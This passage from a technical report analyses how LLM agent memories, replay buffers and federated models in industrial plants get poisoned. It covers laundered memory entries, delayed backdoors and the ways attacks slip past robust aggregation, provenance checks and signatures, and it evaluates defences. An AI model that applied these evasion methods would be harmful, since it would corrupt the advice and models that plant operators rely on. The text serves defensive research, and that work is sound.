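| Several defences together | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check removed about 90% of the successful attacks at the first level, but only 56% at the second and 64% at the third. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot in checks made before saving. That term is somewhat too strong, since the check still stopped more than half of the attacks at the second and third levels.

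Attacks that combine several records fail unless the search returns all the pieces together. When records were checked before being saved, 39% of these attacks got their records into memory but not all into the same search result. Favouring reliable sources worked well against combinations because it only had to push one piece out of the results, but it hardly worked against single records.

Among the types of memory, stores that keep text unchanged were the most vulnerable, and stores that break it into separate facts were the least. Entries from other software or other agents did more damage than entries from users. This is a concern for a plant, where much of an agent's memory would come from alarm systems, databases and agents at other sites.

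When Gao and colleagues removed the planted records from the search results, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became correct again. However, they knew which records to remove, and an operator usually would not.

Other researchers have built attacks at the two harder levels. *MemIncept* generates sets of harmless-looking questions that bias an agent only in combination. *Hidden in Memory* studies false memories about a user that enter through a document, web page or code repository and resurface in later conversations. *DriftGuard* (2026) lists several more, including one that activates only when the conversation turns to a sensitive topic.

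Delayed attacks also make it hard to decide when to test an agent. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina simulated 2,614 multi-step attack sequences of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The colleague describes the results in an article that the technology site Stuff republished. In the last two types, the agent could pass an evaluation of each step until the effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks made the agent's behaviour look worse, then better, before they succeeded.

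The article gives no success rates for such attacks, but it shows why a single test straight after an agent has read a suspicious document may be falsely reassuring. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw something similar in federated models, where a backdoor weakened for a few rounds and then recovered.

### False experience in a replay buffer

A replay buffer for reinforcement learning holds numbers instead of text, but a compromised machine, a faulty sensor or an intruder with write access can corrupt it in much the same way. Besides the situation, the action and the reward, each entry records the situation that came next. In Q-learning, a common training method, the model uses these entries to estimate how much reward an action will bring in the long run. For each entry it draws, it moves its estimate towards

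target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next situation, and Q(s′, a′) is the model's current estimate of the value of taking action a′ there. The formula uses the best available action. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a false entry records a reward of 10 for running a motor hot. If the model learns this reward and there are no others nearby, it will value an action that leads to the hot motor at 9, and the action before that at 8.1. The false reward distorts the estimates even for situations that other machines recorded correctly.

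Correct entries about the same situation reduce the error. If one entry in five records a reward of 10 for a hot motor and the other four record 0, the estimate settles near 2.

A false entry can also do harm repeatedly. If a buffer holds a million steps and training draws 256 of them for every new step, it draws each entry about 256 times before a new one replaces it. To speed up learning, some systems draw an entry more often when the model predicts it badly. An entry that contradicts the accurate ones is hard to predict, so these systems would draw it more often too.

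### A wrong bearing limit in a maintenance log

These experiments took their tasks mostly from hospitals, online shops, offices and general computer work, and none used maintenance logs, alarm histories or plant assistants. How far their results apply to factories is a matter of judgement, and a worked example shows what the answer depends on.

Ten plants of one company share a maintenance log that their agents can read and write. The true inspection limit for a certain fan bearing is 90 °C, but an entry in the log gives 110 °C. An attacker may have put the number in a forged supplier bulletin that an agent processed, or a technician may have copied it from the data sheet of a different bearing, and the log would look the same either way.

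Some weeks later, a bearing at another plant reaches 98 °C. The crew asks its agent whether the fan can run until the planned stop at the end of the month. The agent finds the false entry and answers that the bearing is well within its limit. If the bearing fails before the planned stop, the plant has an unplanned shutdown and perhaps a damaged fan. If it survives, the agent may save a note that seems to confirm the false limit, as in the compressor example.

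Correct entries about the same bearing would make this less likely, as they did in the experiment by Sunil and colleagues. So would access to the manufacturer's data sheet. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained a program to plant false memories in an agent that could look up the true value with a reliable tool. The agent often received the false memory and still answered correctly. This student project at Stanford is weak evidence, but the precaution is easy to take.

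The consequences also depend on what the agent is allowed to do. Many large machines have a protection system that stops them at a fixed temperature, independently of any agent. A false log entry cannot change that temperature unless the agent has permission to adjust it, so the likely harm from an agent that only gives advice is late maintenance. The same entry could lead to much more damage if the agent can adjust alarm limits.

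Sharing the log raises the risk even if each agent seldom acts on a false entry. On OpenClaw, a saved entry influenced a later session 17% of the time. If ten plants each ask about the bearing once and their agents respond independently, the chance that at least one plant gets bad advice is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. If all ten agents run on the same model and respond identically, that chance stays at 17%, but all ten plants would get the bad advice. The real chance is probably between these two figures.

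### Attacks outside the laboratory

Companies have tried to poison the memories of AI assistants to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Many websites now have a button that offers to summarise the page with an AI assistant. In these cases, the button also sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Ready-made software for adding such buttons is freely available.

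All 31 were real businesses, and Microsoft found no criminal hackers among them. Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many assistants saved the instruction or gave biased advice because of it. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour.

Dash and colleagues also mention real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock, but both were demonstrations by security researchers. Kasabji told IT Pro that researchers have so far been the main users of memory poisoning and that attackers have not adopted it widely.

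Neither Microsoft nor IT Pro reports a case in a factory or utility. Few plants are likely to have given agents a shared memory yet, so there has been little to attack. A successful attack could also go unrecognised, because a false maintenance note looks like an ordinary mistake. Someone investigating a failed bearing may have no reason to read what an agent saved weeks earlier.

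## Aggregation rules that limit bad updates

With plain averaging, a single client can move the shared model by any amount, because the average includes every value it sends. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of a minority of bad updates. Such rules are standard in research, but only three of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed list one.

### Median and trimmed mean

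The simplest rules handle each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the values that clients send for one parameter and takes the middle one, or averages the middle two. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest.

Suppose six plants send changes to one parameter. Five honest plants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a compromised plant sends −20. The mean is about −2.5, so the model moves in the wrong direction. The median is 1.0, and so is the trimmed mean if it drops one value at each end. Sending −2,000 instead would not change either result, because it would still be the lowest value.

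By sending a very low value, the attacker still lowers the trimmed mean slightly, to 1.0, compared with the honest plants' average of 1.04.

That influence grows when plants differ. Suppose the five honest plants have different equipment and send 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6, which average 1.2. The compromised plant now sends 0.1. The trimmed mean drops the 2.6 and one of the two 0.1 values and returns 0.85, a shift of 0.35, which is almost nine times as large as before. The median falls from 1.0 to 0.75. The bad value is also closer to the median than the honest 2.6 is, so a filter that removed the most unusual value would remove an honest plant's update. Attacks such as ALIE and Min-Max exploit this spread among honest updates in every parameter at once.

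The median keeps the result within the range of the honest values if fewer than half of the clients are bad. The trimmed mean does the same if there are no more bad clients than values dropped at each end. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) explains that any defence that relies on a majority has such a limit, because malicious clients in the majority would define normal behaviour.

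Robust rules can also suppress useful knowledge. Suppose one parameter matters only for a rare pump fault that one plant out of five has recorded. That plant sends an update of 1 for the parameter, and the other four send 0. Plain averaging moves the parameter by 0.2, but the median and the trimmed mean both return 0, so the other plants get no information about the fault. A backdoor update from the same plant could look identical, so a rule based only on these numbers can't block the backdoor and still accept the update about the pump fault.

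### Rules that compare whole updates

Krum considers all parameters together. It gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to the updates closest to it, and selects the update with the lowest score:

score(i) = Σ ‖g_i − g_j‖², over the n − f − 2 updates g_j closest to g_i

Here n is the number of clients and f is the number of bad clients the operator wants to withstand. In the first example, with n = 6 and f = 1, Krum scores each value against its three nearest neighbours. A value of 1.0 scores 0.02 and −20 scores more than 1,300, so Krum returns 1.0.

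Krum keeps only one update, so it discards most of the honest plants' work. Multi-Krum, a common variant, averages several of the best-scoring updates. Both assume that honest updates lie close together. For the five plants with different equipment, Krum with f = 1 would return 0.5 even without an attacker, which is less than half their average of 1.2.

Norm clipping shortens any update whose length exceeds a limit c and leaves its direction unchanged:

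g′ = g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

Clipping with a limit of 1.2 changes the value −20 to −1.2, and the average of the six values is then 0.67. This directly counters model replacement, which depends on greatly enlarged updates. It does not stop harmful updates of ordinary size, and the harm grows with each additional bad client.

FLTrust needs a small trusted dataset, called the root dataset. The aggregator trains on it and obtains its own update g₀, against which it measures each client's update:

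t_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g₀))

The cosine is 1 if two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. FLTrust rescales every update to the length of g₀, then averages the rescaled updates with the weights t_i. An update that points away from g₀ gets no weight, however many clients send it, so FLTrust doesn't need most clients to be honest. In the phone test of the XFED attack, accuracy fell by only 2 points with a defence of this type.

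Han and colleagues note that FLTrust relies heavily on the root dataset. In industry, someone would have to collect data that represent every plant. If a plant's update changes only parameters that the root data do not affect, its cosine is 0 and the aggregator gives it no weight. The plant with the rare pump fault could also lose its influence this way.

FoolsGold is designed to defend against an attacker who controls several clients. It assumes that these clients share a goal and therefore send more similar updates than honest clients do, so it reduces the weight of clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction. Krum does the reverse and favours updates that resemble one another. FoolsGold can miss a single compromised plant, because no other client is sending similar malicious updates, and it might reduce the weight of two honest plants that have identical machines.

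| Rule | Main assumption | Bad clients it withstands | In a federation of five plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Honest values for each parameter are similar | Fewer than half | Two |
| Trimmed mean | Honest values for each parameter are similar | As many as it drops at each end | One or two |
| Krum | Honest updates lie close together | f, if n ≥ 2f + 3 | One |
| Norm clipping | Harmful updates are unusually large | No fixed number | Limits the size of each plant's contribution |
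| FLTrust | The root dataset represents all clients | No fixed number | Depends on the root dataset |
| FoolsGold | Attackers' updates are more alike than honest ones | No fixed number, if they are similar | Can miss a single attacker |

The numbers in the table describe when a rule's result stays under some control. They don't mean that an attack has no effect.

### Krum's limit for small federations

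Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3, where n is the number of plants in the federation and f is the number of bad ones. Five plants with one bad one just meet this condition, since 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. Withstanding two bad plants would require seven plants in total.

Krum can fail when two plants are compromised but it is set to tolerate only one. Suppose three honest plants send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and two compromised plants both send 0.7. With n = 5 and f = 1, Krum scores each value by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours and selects the value with the lowest score. The compromised values are identical and 0.2 from the nearest honest value, so each scores 0.04. The best honest score is 0.05. Krum therefore selects 0.7, which is lower than any value an honest plant sent.

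If one plant in a five-plant federation is offline for a round, n falls to 4 and Krum's guarantee no longer covers even one bad plant. The median would still withstand one bad plant out of four. Operators also have to choose f in advance, although they seldom know how many plants an attacker might control.

### When the server cannot see the updates

All six rules require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. In a common version, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, and one client adds it to its update while the other subtracts it from its own. The random numbers cancel in the sum, so the server learns the total but not what any client contributed.

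Suppose the updates from plants A and B are 1.0 and 1.1, and the update from the compromised plant C is −20. After masking, the server might receive 3.0 from A, −25.9 from B and 5.0 from C. Both sets of values add up to −17.9, so the average is unchanged. But B, an honest plant, now looks like the outlier, and a median of the masked values would be meaningless. Real systems choose the random numbers so that a masked value reveals nothing about the original.

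Clients could clip their own updates before masking them, as in SecureDyn-FL (described below), but an attacker who controls the client software can skip this step.

A federation that wants both secrecy and filtering therefore has to give someone or something limited access to the updates. In DP2Guard, Han and colleagues use two servers that must not cooperate. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. The servers subtract the average from the parts they hold. The first server then passes its results to the second, which adds the matching parts together. The random numbers cancel, and the second server obtains

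d_i = g_i − ḡ

where g_i is a client's update and ḡ is the average of all updates. It uses these differences to look for malicious clients.

Han and colleagues state that neither server learns anything about individual updates, but their own equations imply otherwise. The second server chooses the clients' final weights τ_i, which add up to 1, and the system publishes the weighted average G. The second server can therefore calculate

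ḡ = G − Σ τ_i · d_i

and add ḡ to each d_i to recover every client's update exactly. Plants that use this design would have to trust the second server with the information they wanted to hide.

### DP2Guard and image data

Five defences from 2025 and 2026 add to earlier methods. DP2Guard summarises each update in two numbers, which measure how far it departs along the main direction in which updates vary and how well its direction agrees with the others. It then sorts the clients into two groups and, if the groups are clearly separate, excludes the smaller one. It also adjusts each client's weight as that client earns or loses trust over time.

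Han and colleagues tested their method on standard sets of handwritten digits, clothing images and photographs, although their paper's title refers to industrial devices. They simulated 50 clients, of which 10% to 40% were malicious. The table shows the shared model's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs when clients had different mixes of images.

| Rule | Fang attack, 20% malicious | Fang attack, 40% malicious | Min-Max, 20% malicious | Min-Max, 40% malicious |
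|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 35.4 | 10.0 | 53.4 | 34.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 50.8 | 24.3 | 58.0 | 43.6 |
| FLTrust | 64.5 | 60.7 | 64.5 | 61.2 |
| DP2Guard | 66.5 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 65.7 |

With 20 malicious clients out of 50, Krum's condition still holds, since 2 × 20 + 3 = 43, which is less than 50. Yet Multi-Krum's accuracy fell to 24% under the Fang attack, so meeting the condition does not ensure a useful model. DP2Guard did slightly better than FLTrust without needing a root dataset. The small differences warrant some caution, because a few results are identical to the first decimal place under two different attacks. On evenly distributed clothing images, for example, all four of FLTrust's figures are the same for Fang and Min-Max.

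Each client sends twice as much data as usual, but computing time stayed close to that of plain averaging with up to 200 clients.

The attackers adapted only partly to the defence. In the Fang attack, they knew the honest updates and the aggregation rule, but Han and colleagues describe no attack designed to make DP2Guard's two numbers look normal. They also say the trust scores work well against clients that alternate between good and bad behaviour, but they report no test of this. Their tuning experiment shows a possible weakness. When the scores depended too heavily on past behaviour, malicious clients kept high trust for long periods and the model learned more slowly.

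Excluding the smaller group is risky in a small federation. If one of five plants has unusual machines, it could form the smaller group by itself in every round, and its trust score would fall even though it had done nothing wrong.

### Two defences for intrusion detection

*PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026) used data closer to industrial practice: one dataset of general network traffic and one of traffic from industrial and other connected devices. In place of a central server, several organisations run a shared ledger that records and checks the updates. The defence takes the second-to-last layer of each client's model, which holds a condensed description of the input, and compresses it further. It then compares the result with the same layer of the previous shared model and sorts the clients into two groups by similarity. Only updates from the larger group enter the average.

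Two, four or eight of the 20 clients were malicious from the first of ten rounds. With eight attackers and uneven data, the undefended model scored between 0.37 and 0.44 under untargeted attacks, while PenTiDef scored between 0.88 and 0.95. The best possible score is 1, but the tables omit the metric's name.

The attackers may not be responsible for the whole difference. Under label flipping on the general traffic, the undefended model scored 0.36 with two attackers and 0.41 with eight. If attacks were the main cause of the low scores, more attackers should have lowered them further. The tables don't include an undefended score without attackers, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the uneven data. Phan and colleagues also included backdoors but reported no attack success rate, so a good overall score doesn't show that the backdoors failed.

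PenTiDef took 31 to 33 minutes to train, compared with 41 to 75 minutes for two similar defences. The random noise that clients add to their updates for privacy lowered performance by about 0.01. Some of the attacks were designed to defeat Krum or the median, but none was designed to defeat PenTiDef. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that its resistance to highly adaptive attackers and to colluding clients is still unclear.

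*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) relies on a trusted auditor that issues the encryption keys and checks the updates. The auditor groups similar updates, measures how far each one lies from its group and tracks how this distance changes between rounds. It accepts, down-weights or rejects each update accordingly. Most of the tests used traffic from household and office devices infected with botnet software, divided among 20 clients.

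Robust aggregation can perform worse than plain averaging when data is very uneven across clients. In one such test, malicious clients labelled normal traffic as attacks. Plain averaging reached 97.4% accuracy and SecureDyn-FL 96.7%, while trimmed mean, FLTrust and two other defences fell to 46 or 47%. Attack records make up 47% of the dataset, so a detector that flagged all traffic as an attack would score about the same. Soomro and colleagues attribute plain averaging's good result to the honest majority of clients, whose updates diluted the malicious ones. The robust rules may have removed honest clients whose data looked unusual.

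When malicious clients enlarged their updates instead, plain averaging and trimmed mean both fell to 45%, while SecureDyn-FL reached 97%. A rule that helps against one attack can therefore perform worse against another attack than no defence would. FLTrust's results also differ sharply between studies. It worked well in Han and colleagues' tests, where the clients' data were less uneven, but the attacks and datasets also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

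Soomro and colleagues report accuracies between 96.7% and 99.5% even when half the clients were malicious. No defence that relies on an honest majority could be expected to achieve such accuracy under those conditions. One passage in the paper describes training the auditor on updates already labelled benign or malicious, which might explain the result, but few plants would have such examples. The comparison with other intrusion detection systems is weaker evidence, because the curves showing how quickly each system learned are synthetic and based on its reported final accuracy.

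According to its abstract, SecureDyn-FL detects adaptive attacks, but the paper's description of the attacker excludes both adaptive attacks and collusion between clients. The method also requires encryption on every device and an auditor that all members trust. Competing manufacturers could find it harder to agree on such an auditor than to pay for the computing time.

### Learning what normal updates look like

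An aggregator can learn in advance how honest updates usually behave, instead of only comparing clients within a round. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) begins with several rounds that are assumed to be free of attacks. The aggregator groups updates by direction, takes the largest group as normal and records how similar its members are. In later rounds it accepts only updates that fit this pattern. It can therefore also remove poor updates that have an innocent cause.

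Sameera and colleagues tested GShield on tabular and image data. They report that removing malicious and low-quality clients improved accuracy on the targeted class by 43% to 65%. The attackers only flipped labels and did not try to imitate the learned pattern.

The attack-free start is a strong assumption. A sensor that is already faulty when its plant joins could influence the pattern, especially if several plants have the same fault. The pattern may also go out of date. When a plant installs a new machine, its honest updates change, and the filter could reject them when the other plants could learn something new from them.

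Shome and Eiers look for a different sign of manipulation, the effect of compression on an update. Many federations compress updates to save bandwidth, which discards some detail. The amount discarded depends on the structure of the update, which an attack may alter. Their method, CRAFT, describes the effect of compression with a "compression footprint" of five numbers, including the error introduced and the reduction in file size.

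A malicious client could lie about its footprint, so the server measures the footprint itself by decompressing each update, adjusting its scale and compressing it again. A weighted median gives less weight to clients whose footprints are far from the majority's. Clients send no extra data, but the server has to compress every update once more.

In the main tests, nine of 25 clients were malicious. Across three datasets and six standard attacks, CRAFT was the most accurate method in seven of 18 cases and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. This makes it competitive with six older rules but not clearly better. The attackers in these tests did not shape their updates to produce a normal footprint.

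Shome and Eiers argue that such attackers would face a trade-off, because a change large enough to do serious damage is also more likely to alter the footprint. This is plausible for attacks on overall accuracy, but less so for backdoors, which can do their damage through a small change and which CRAFT is not meant to stop. In CRAFT's tests, all clients also had similar data. If plants have different equipment, the footprints of their honest updates may differ too, which would make the majority pattern less reliable for identifying bad updates.

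### Idealised tests

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and identified six flaws in experimental design that can create a false sense of security. They re-examined three representative defences and found that these flaws had led to wrong conclusions about robustness.

The lack of tests against fully adaptive attackers matters most for a plant choosing a defence. Good results against attacks that predate a defence are weak evidence that it will stop an intruder who adapts between rounds. They are more relevant to careless attackers and accidents.

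Agbemenu, Tchao and colleagues reviewed 140 studies in *A Systematic Review on the Practicality of Poisoning Defenses in Federated IoT Systems* and reached a similar verdict for connected devices. They divided the defences into single methods, hybrids and combinations of several methods, and found that researchers clearly prefer hybrids. DP2Guard, with its two measures and trust scores, fits this trend. They also found a large gap between experimental assumptions and real network conditions, and weaknesses in how studies describe attackers and measure success.

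According to a summary by the researchers' own DIPPER Lab, many defences assume that all devices are the same type and that the network works perfectly. These conclusions come from a review of published studies, not from running the defences on real equipment.

The review also stresses that small devices have little computing power. This matters less for plants, which can usually afford a server that runs any of these rules. The assumption that clients are uniform is a greater problem for plants because their equipment differs.

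## Signed updates and records of origin

A digital signature can establish which plant sent an update and whether someone changed it on the way. Robust aggregation can't do this because it examines only the numbers in the update. For entries in a shared memory, a record of origin does a similar job to a signature.

### One signed round

In a federation of ten plants, plant 4 has a private key, a secret number that should never leave the plant. The aggregator has the matching public key, which it can use to check plant 4's signatures but not to produce them.

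In round 12, plant 4 trains on version 11 of the shared model. Its software computes a hash of the update, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one parameter. The software puts this hash in a message with the plant's name, the round number and a hash of version 11, then signs the message and sends it with the update.

The aggregator recomputes the hash, checks the signature and compares the round number and starting model with its own records. It accepts only one update from each plant per round. After averaging the updates, it signs the new model together with its version number, 12. Each plant checks this signature before installing the model and refuses any version older than the one it already runs.

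| Attack | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| An outsider sends an update in plant 4's name | The outsider doesn't have plant 4's private key |
| Someone changes the update in transit | The hash no longer matches |
| Someone resends plant 4's update from round 9 | The signed message names round 9 |
| Someone offers the plants an old shared model with a known flaw | Its version number is too low |

Version numbers don't help if an intruder blocks new models, because the plant keeps its old model and receives nothing to reject. If each signed message included an expiry date, the plant could raise an alarm when its model expired before a new one arrived.

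These checks don't examine the content of an update. An intruder who controls plant 4's training software can use it to sign a poisoned update with the correct key, and the aggregator will accept it. Storing the key in a security chip prevents the intruder from copying the key, but the intruder can still use the chip to sign updates.

Signatures still help after an incident. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, argues that any response to poisoning depends on evidence of who acted, what changed and when. An archive of signed updates provides much of this evidence. Under secure aggregation, however, the archive would contain only masked values, so it would show which plants took part but not what each one contributed.

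The survey also warns that a compromised server can give different clients different models. These models could all carry valid signatures and the same version number. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) mentions a simple countermeasure in which clients send one another a hash of the model they received and continue only if the hashes match.

### What attestation adds

A signature identifies the key but not the software that used it, so remote attestation is used to provide evidence about the software. As a computer starts, it stores a hash of each program in a security chip before running that program. The aggregator later sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the stored hashes. The aggregator compares the hashes with those of the approved training software. The random number prevents a compromised machine from reusing an old signed response.

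An attacker who cannot replace the training software has to poison the training data instead, which is usually a weaker attack. It can still succeed in a small federation, as in the four-client surveillance study, where the compromised client's software would have passed attestation.

The hashes also describe programs as they were at start-up, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in an approved program while it runs may leave them unchanged. Every legitimate software update changes the hashes, so someone has to keep the approved list current, or the check will exclude honest plants. An older controller without a security chip could join through a newer computer beside it, but the report would then cover only the newer computer.

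### Signing finished models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its software for signing finished models in April 2025. It works with models of any format and size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). A signed package contains a hash of each file, the signature and, optionally, details such as the version. The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed all models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs models automatically when users upload them. Such a signature shows that a model hasn't changed since the upload, but a model that already contained a backdoor would also get a valid signature.

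Signing keys that last for years are a risk because someone may steal them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative in which the training system obtains a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model, and a public log records the signature. A company that watches the log can notice when an insider signs a model in its name. An aggregator on an isolated plant network couldn't reach this public service, but the OpenSSF software also accepts ordinary key pairs and, according to OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1*, keys stored in hardware devices. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) defines maturity levels for organisations that want to introduce signing in stages.

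A plant can't tell from a signature alone which version it should be running. Software update frameworks address this problem. The Update Framework (TUF) uses separate keys for separate tasks. Some are used to approve files, another is used to confirm at short intervals which version is newest, and important changes can require several keys at once. Uptane adapts TUF to cars. One server provides approved software, signed with keys that its operators keep offline, and another selects the version for each car. The car's main computer accepts software only if the information from both servers matches.

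A federation could use the same division. Its aggregator produces a new model every round, so the aggregator's signing key has to be online, where an intruder might reach it. Engineers could keep a second key offline and use it to sign only the few versions that plants install on their machines.

Governments also recommend signatures for training data. The US National Security Agency issued *AI Data Security* (2025) jointly with other US agencies and international partners, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure to review it. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the guidance's ten steps, one of which is to authenticate trusted revisions of data with digital signatures. If a plant signs each day's records from its historian, later relabeling an attack as normal operation will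 make the signature invalid. Sensor readings that were already wrong when the plant signed the records will still carry a valid signature.

An individual Internet-Draft by Sharif, which is not a standard, proposes a chain of signed statements linking the training data to each output of the model.

### Proofs about updates the server cannot see

Secure aggregation hides each update from the server, but a client can still use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that its update is small enough. Such a proof shows that a number meets a condition without revealing the number.

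Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) built a system of this kind in *RoFL*. Each client first sends a commitment to every parameter of its update, which hides the value but prevents the client from changing it later. The client then proves that each committed value lies within a limit set by the server. The server can add up the commitments without seeing the individual values, so it can check that the total it decrypts matches the total of the committed values.

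Suppose three plants try to send 1.0, 1.1 and −20, and the limit is 1.2 in either direction. The third plant cannot produce a valid proof for −20, so the worst value it can send is −1.2, which makes the average 0.3 instead of about −6.

RoFL can also limit the length of the whole update, which depends on the sum of the squared parameters. The client must still prove that each parameter is small, because the cryptography uses numbers that wrap around to zero at a maximum. If they wrapped around at 100, a parameter of 10 would have a square of 0 and escape the limit.

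Lycklama's group set the limit at 1.5 times the median length that clients report. A minority of clients lying about their lengths cannot push the median outside the range that honest clients report.

Such limits were tested on images of digits, with 30 clients per round, and on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 40. A suitable limit stopped model replacement by a single client. It also stopped a client that attacked in every round, as long as the backdoor concerned common inputs.

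Backdoors for rare inputs still succeeded, but took longer. A backdoor for an unusual way of writing the digit 7 reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds, and one for aircraft in a particular airline's colours reached it after 500. Lycklama and colleagues argue that no limit on update size can block these backdoors without also preventing the model from learning genuine rare cases. They consider the risk acceptable in large deployments, where the server seldom selects the same phone many times.

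This reassurance doesn't apply to plants that take part in every round. With weekly averaging, 75 rounds take almost a year and a half. But the attacker in these tests supplied only about 3% of each average, so an attacker controlling one of five plants would probably need less time.

The table gives the cost of proving that each parameter is within a limit, for a model with about 262,000 parameters.

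| | RoFL, all parameters | RoFL, random sample | ACORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's computing time | 154 s on a large cloud machine, 477 s on a small one | 9 s on the large machine | 76 s on a laptop |
| Upload per client | 51 MB | About 51 MB | 0.84 MB |
| Server's computing time | 19 s per client | 3 s per client | 143 s for 500 clients |

ACORN uses more compact commitments and proofs. In end-to-end tests on four training tasks, it added at most 5% to the upload that secure aggregation already needs. The client's time per round rose by a factor of 1.8 to 5.5 in three of the tasks and about 21 in the fourth, where training took less than a second. A phone took about three times as long as the laptop to produce the proofs. All these measurements come from consumer devices and cloud machines, not industrial controllers. But even the 477 seconds on RoFL's small machine, which had two virtual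 processors, would hardly matter to a federation that averages once a week.

RoFL's faster version checks only a random sample of parameters, which the server chooses after the client has committed to all of them. If at least 0.5% of the parameters exceed the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has less than a 1 in 100 million chance of missing them all. An attacker who changes only a handful of parameters would probably escape detection. Lycklama's group believes such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell and colleagues reject sampling in a similar system because a large change to one or a few parameters can corrupt a model.

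The ACORN version in the table can detect an invalid update but must then abandon the round, so one compromised plant could halt training indefinitely. A second version identifies the sender and continues without it. Bell's group did not benchmark this version, and its security proof assumes that the server follows the protocol.

A valid proof in either system concerns only the size of an update. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* that an update from invented sensor data can pass as easily as one from real data.

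### How a memory entry loses its origin

Software can label each memory entry with its origin, such as an email or an engineer. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways an untrusted origin can disappear. In the bearing example, a forged supplier bulletin gave an inspection limit of 110 °C instead of 90 °C.

- In a summary, the agent restates the bulletin in its own words, and the software files the new note as the agent's own work.
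- In a tool echo, the agent enters 110 °C in the plant's planning software, which returns a maintenance schedule based on that limit. The schedule looks trustworthy because trusted software produced it.
- In apparent corroboration, several forged documents agree with one another, or agents at several plants write notes that all go back to the same bulletin.

Honest mistakes can lose their origin in the same ways. If a technician copies the limit from the wrong data sheet, a summary of that entry will look the same as a summary of the forged one.

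Louck calls the deliberate version "laundering". It gets past defences that judge an entry by its wording, because a summary can sound harmless. It also gets past many defences that follow a recorded chain from one entry to the next, because a paraphrase can break the chain.

### Tying authority to origin

In TMA-NM, a design Louck published in June 2026, a separate program called the monitor labels each entry when the agent saves it. The label depends on the channel through which the information arrived, never on any claims in the text about itself. Information from users and trusted tools can justify an action, such as a payment or a changed setting, but information from outside cannot.

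An entry derived from several sources inherits the lowest level of trust among them. The agent's summary of the bulletin therefore still counts as outside information, and so does the maintenance schedule.

Outside information can gain authority either when at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or when a user approves the action. Each approval is valid once and only for an exact value, so approval for 95 °C cannot be used to set 110 °C.

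Louck compared the design with three other kinds of defence on eight language models. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust scores based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Recorded chain of derivation | 0% | 47% |
| Control of data flows within one session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

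Trust scores gave no protection against laundering. Under TMA-NM, none of the 192 attempts on each route succeeded, which puts the true success rate for attacks of this kind below about 2%. TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed, and it always asked the user when outside information lacked confirmation.

In a smaller test, a language model rated how malicious each entry looked. Any setting that stopped all laundered attacks also blocked every legitimate action. At settings that allowed all legitimate actions, at least 26% of the attacks got through.

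TMA-NM forbids exactly the actions that the test counts as successful attacks, so the zeros are less surprising than they look. In practice, the harder problem is assigning the labels correctly. Signed replies from tools can help by letting the monitor verify where information came from. When Louck let the attacker control one trusted source, no attack succeeded. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% succeeded, and requiring three confirmations brought the rate back to zero. Two sources that share an owner or supplier count as one, so two plants that copied a limit from the same data sheet should not count as independent.

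The rule for tool echoes checks only the inputs to a particular call. If an agent saves the false limit in a plant's maintenance database and another agent asks for it weeks later, the query contains nothing suspicious, so the rule misses the false limit. To prevent this, the database would have to store the label with the number.

TMA-NM controls an agent's actions but not its answers. It would prevent an agent from raising an alarm limit to 110 °C because of the bulletin. The agent could still tell a crew that 98 °C is safe, although the answer should show where the limit came from. Louck also does not cover memory shared between agents. In a log that ten plants use, each monitor would have to rely on the labels that the other nine assign.

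### Using origin to rank search results

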